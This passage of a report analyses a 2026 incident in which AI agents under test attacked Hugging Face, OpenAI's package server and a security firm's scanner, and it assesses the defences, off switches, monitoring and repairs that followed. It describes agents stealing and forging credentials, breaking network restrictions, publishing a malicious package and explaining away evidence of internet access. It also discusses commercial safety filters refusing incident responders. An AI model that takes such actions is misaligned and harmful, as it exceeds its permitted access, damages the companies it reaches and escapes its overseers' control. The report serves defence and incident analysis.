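Some workers need credentials. A company can give each job its own token, which might let the worker read one dataset for ten minutes and do nothing else.

Short-lived credentials would have helped only partly in the July attack. The first stolen credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after a worker had returned them, so a ten-minute token would have expired before it was posted. But the agent that stole them could have used them at once, and other agents, which repeated the attack with their own files, could have collected new tokens each time.

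Limiting what a token allows would have done more to stop these attacks. When one agent obtained temporary credentials for a worker's machine, the cluster refused its requests for wider access. But in another case, according to OpenAI, an agent used a worker's credentials to read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's cluster-management tool, and that secret let it list about 54 possible connections to clusters. Other agents used stolen credentials to join an outside computer to the company's internal network, which got them past the network restrictions around its source code.

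Token expiry also doesn't stop an attacker who holds the key that signs new tokens. The agents forged a Hugging Face token from stolen signing material to download a private CyberGym file, and did something similar at OpenAI with Artifactory's key. A company can keep such keys in a separate device that signs tokens but never releases the key. An attacker who takes over the server can then get tokens signed only until they lose access to it.

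At the security company, a credential that could only submit the result of one scan would not have given access to the live database. But this arrangement needs a service that issues tokens all day. Every worker depends on that service, and it becomes an attractive target itself.

### Compare fingerprints before running anything

A cryptographic fingerprint is a number that a computer calculates from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, it always has 64 digits in base 16, whatever the file's size. The fingerprint of the word `hello` begins with `2cf24dba`, and that of `Hello` begins with `185f8db3`. There are about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given one.

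A container image comes with a list of its parts and their fingerprints, and the image's own fingerprint is calculated from that list. Changing a program in any part changes that part's fingerprint, which changes the list and therefore the image's fingerprint.

A machine with the genuine CyberGym image's fingerprint on record would not have run the agents' substitute, because the fingerprint it calculated for the substitute would not have matched.

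This works only for files that someone has already approved. For new versions, a company can check the author's signature. The author signs the file's fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder approved exactly this file. A company can then accept updates from authors it trusts, as long as nobody has stolen their keys.

Someone has to keep the list of approved fingerprints current, and a machine that relies on the list won't receive an urgent security update until someone adds that update's fingerprint.

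Neither check would have stopped the package on PyPI. The scanners received exactly the file Claude had published, and a valid signature would only have confirmed that the file came from its unknown author. The malicious datasets at Hugging Face were also exactly what their uploaders had made.

### Notice the attack and stop it

No security team could have investigated the HDF5 file in the three minutes before it leaked credentials. But a responder who noticed the leak within an hour could have revoked the credentials and switched off HDF5 previews long before agents ran their first command. Stopping the whole loader at that point would also have prevented the template injection.

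The monitoring needed for this was ordinary. Elastic points out that its existing detection rules cover the types of behaviour seen in the intrusion. But Elastic sells those rules and matched them to the attack afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so this doesn't show that a customer would have caught the agents in time.

The company that runs the agents has more time to detect an attack before it happens. Claude took about 1,400 actions before it published its package, and OpenAI's agents discussed Hugging Face for days before breaking in. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging in hindsight, and an alert only helps if people act on it. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about the package server on 27 June, and staff let the test continue.

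OpenAI has since changed its rules for staff, as described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would probably have stopped the run if the alert had been classed as serious enough.

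On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job still took two and a half hours. At the pace of the July attack on its busiest day, agents would take about 800 actions in that time.

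OpenAI then built a central off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, enough time for about three actions at the July pace. That doesn't include the time people take to decide to stop the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that if the system fails or someone tampers with it, models aren't permitted to continue until it works again. A model therefore couldn't keep itself running by sabotaging the switch, but a fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

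OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models. Only the agents' owner can switch them off, so Hugging Face could revoke its credentials and block connections, but it couldn't end the test at OpenAI.

| Defence | Hugging Face's workers | OpenAI's package server | The security company's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only data formats | Stops both main attacks, not the memory leak | May stop the gem, not the image | No effect |
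| Short list of operations | Stops both main attacks if the list is strict enough | May stop the gem, not the image | No effect |
| Disposable workers without secrets or network | Limits the damage | Limits the damage from the gem | Limits the damage |
| Separate, short-lived credentials | Slows the attack | Little effect once the signing key leaks | Limits the damage |
| Fingerprints and signatures | No effect | Stops the image, not the gem | No effect |
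| Detection and shutdown | Too late for the first leak, in time for the first command | In time if staff act on the alert | In time only if someone is watching the agent |

An operator who can afford only one of these defences should probably start with the workers, because that defence helps in all three cases and doesn't require anyone to predict the next flaw or be on duty when it appears.

### What the companies have changed

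Hugging Face closed both ways in and replaced the stolen credentials within days. It also reports stricter admission controls, which are rules a cluster applies before it starts a container. Such rules can block a container that has access to its host machine's files, like the one the agents had started. The July list of repairs doesn't include removing long-lived credentials from the workers, although these made the first attack so damaging. Replacing stolen credentials ends the thief's access, but another attacker could steal and use the new ones if they are kept in the same place.

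OpenAI stopped the tests and cut its research containers off from Artifactory. On 25 July, it ended all use of the research model that had led the attack. By 18 August, it had also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

One of OpenAI's August requirements is stronger isolation for code that a model writes and for software that an attacker could compromise while it processes the model's output. The second part applies directly to automatic ingestion, as when Artifactory read the agents' gem.

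OpenAI's plan of 26 August lists most of its measures under the heading "Changes made", but the text often describes work that had only begun. By 18 November, when it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, several of the unfinished items were in place, according to 日本時事新聞:

| Measure at OpenAI | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access during research | Blocked for high-risk work, being narrowed elsewhere | Frontier models train offline |
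| Monitoring | Expanding to all work in which models use tools | Covers all research use of frontier models and all internal use with tools |
| Stopping a run | Central tool in development | Works for all frontier research, with a 35-second delay |
| Attacking its own defences with AI | First assessments under way | Continuous, with its strongest models |

The September incident happened between these two dates and shows that the August measures left a gap. OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and adding two independent blocks.

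OpenAI is still extending the off switch to its other research jobs and trying to remove the 35-second delay. It would also like to write a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, before continuing a large training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, describes this as an aspiration and offers early guidelines.

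The strictest isolation also ends when OpenAI's staff begin to use a model in their daily work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk and requires a safety review first.

Anthropic's problem was different because its model didn't have to break out of anything. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. As part of an effort that began in April, Anthropic had already set its own clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but this didn't help in July because the test with the open connection ran in another company's environment.

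Anthropic has built a monitor for its internal cybersecurity tests that can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. It is meant to react when a model unexpectedly gets internet access, as happened before the package appeared on PyPI. Anthropic also isolated its riskiest internal tests more strongly. A search of recent internal tests found that models had used various configuration mistakes, none of which had let them compromise an outside system.

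For outside testers, Anthropic now asks that

- the test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation,
- the key for using the model stays outside the environment,
- the tester confirms that the task can be solved, and
- the instructions tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none.

The last point would have mattered in July, when the model used the false statement to explain away evidence that it was online. Other companies have committed to these practices, so their value depends on how carefully each company follows them. Anthropic resumed external tests once the practices were in place. At the end of August, some risky training environments were still paused, and work continued on controls to stop Anthropic's staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

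Outsiders have examined the incidents more than the repairs. CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research focused mainly on the incident in their work on OpenAI's case, as does METR's agreed review of Anthropic. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists to investigate and to review its security policies. OpenAI checked JFrog's fixes more directly by helping to reproduce the flaws and validate the patches.

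### How Hugging Face used language models to investigate

The language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped reveal the July attack. A preview that returns text, a credential used from a new location and an unusual request inside a cluster might each look like a minor fault, but together they suggest a break-in.

Hugging Face then had to work out what more than 17,000 recorded actions had achieved. At one minute per action, a single analyst would have needed more than seven working weeks. The company instead gave the log to agents, which reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, collected traces that could help identify the same attackers elsewhere, and separated actions that had an effect from activity that looked like a decoy.

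Finishing this within hours probably helped with the most urgent decision, which credentials to revoke. But Hugging Face's first public account wrongly described the HDF5 attack as running code. It isn't clear whether a model or a person made that mistake. The correction took eleven days, and in the meantime other companies were checking their own systems against the first version.

### Why commercial models refused to help

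Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of the attackers' commands and code. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because, according to Hugging Face, they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, so no provider's filter could block its requests. The log, which mentioned stolen credentials, also never left the company. Hugging Face would have had that reason to prefer running its own model even if the commercial ones had worked.

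The filters have a sound purpose, because a defender studying a piece of attack code and an attacker trying to repair it both ask what it does and why it failed. The provider sees mainly the text, and anyone can claim to be investigating a break-in. The possible harm is also growing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Wrongly helping an attacker may harm thousands of people, while a defender who is wrongly refused loses time and may find another model.

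Filters protect people only while attackers lack a good alternative. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, counts more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told a conference in November that open models were getting almost as good as the leading ones. Kurtz's company sells protection against such attacks, but he is right about the trend. In May, the gap between open and leading models was still wide, at least on ExploitGym. If attackers can soon get nearly the same help elsewhere, refusals will mostly burden people who follow the rules.

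Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It asked the providers to consider the problem and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

### What defenders can use now

A provider can consider who is asking as well as what they ask. OpenAI was already planning special access for defenders before the July attack, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. Its programme for this, Daybreak, now gives stronger cybersecurity capabilities to experts and researchers it has vetted, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November. Anthropic gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity filters, and in August it was preparing safety practices for those partners.

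Vetting would solve Hugging Face's problem for companies that applied before they were attacked. A company that has just discovered a break-in can't wait for approval, and small companies may never have thought of applying. Attackers would also have a reason to steal vetted accounts. People accidentally leave tokens in public files, and a token for an unfiltered model would be far more dangerous than the Hugging Face tokens that agents found in July.

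OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage, and that developers and governments should give them advanced AI before strong attack capabilities become widely available. OpenAI would profit from selling those tools, but the argument about timing also holds for open models, which defenders can use to prepare today.

*Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, is a practical guide for companies that want to run an open model themselves. To prepare, these companies need suitable hardware, and staff who have tried the model on old logs before they depend on it. One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, are enough to run GLM-5.2 for this purpose. If that is right, many medium-sized companies could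 afford the hardware. Those that can't could at least apply for vetted access before they need it and decide which logs they would be willing to send to a provider.
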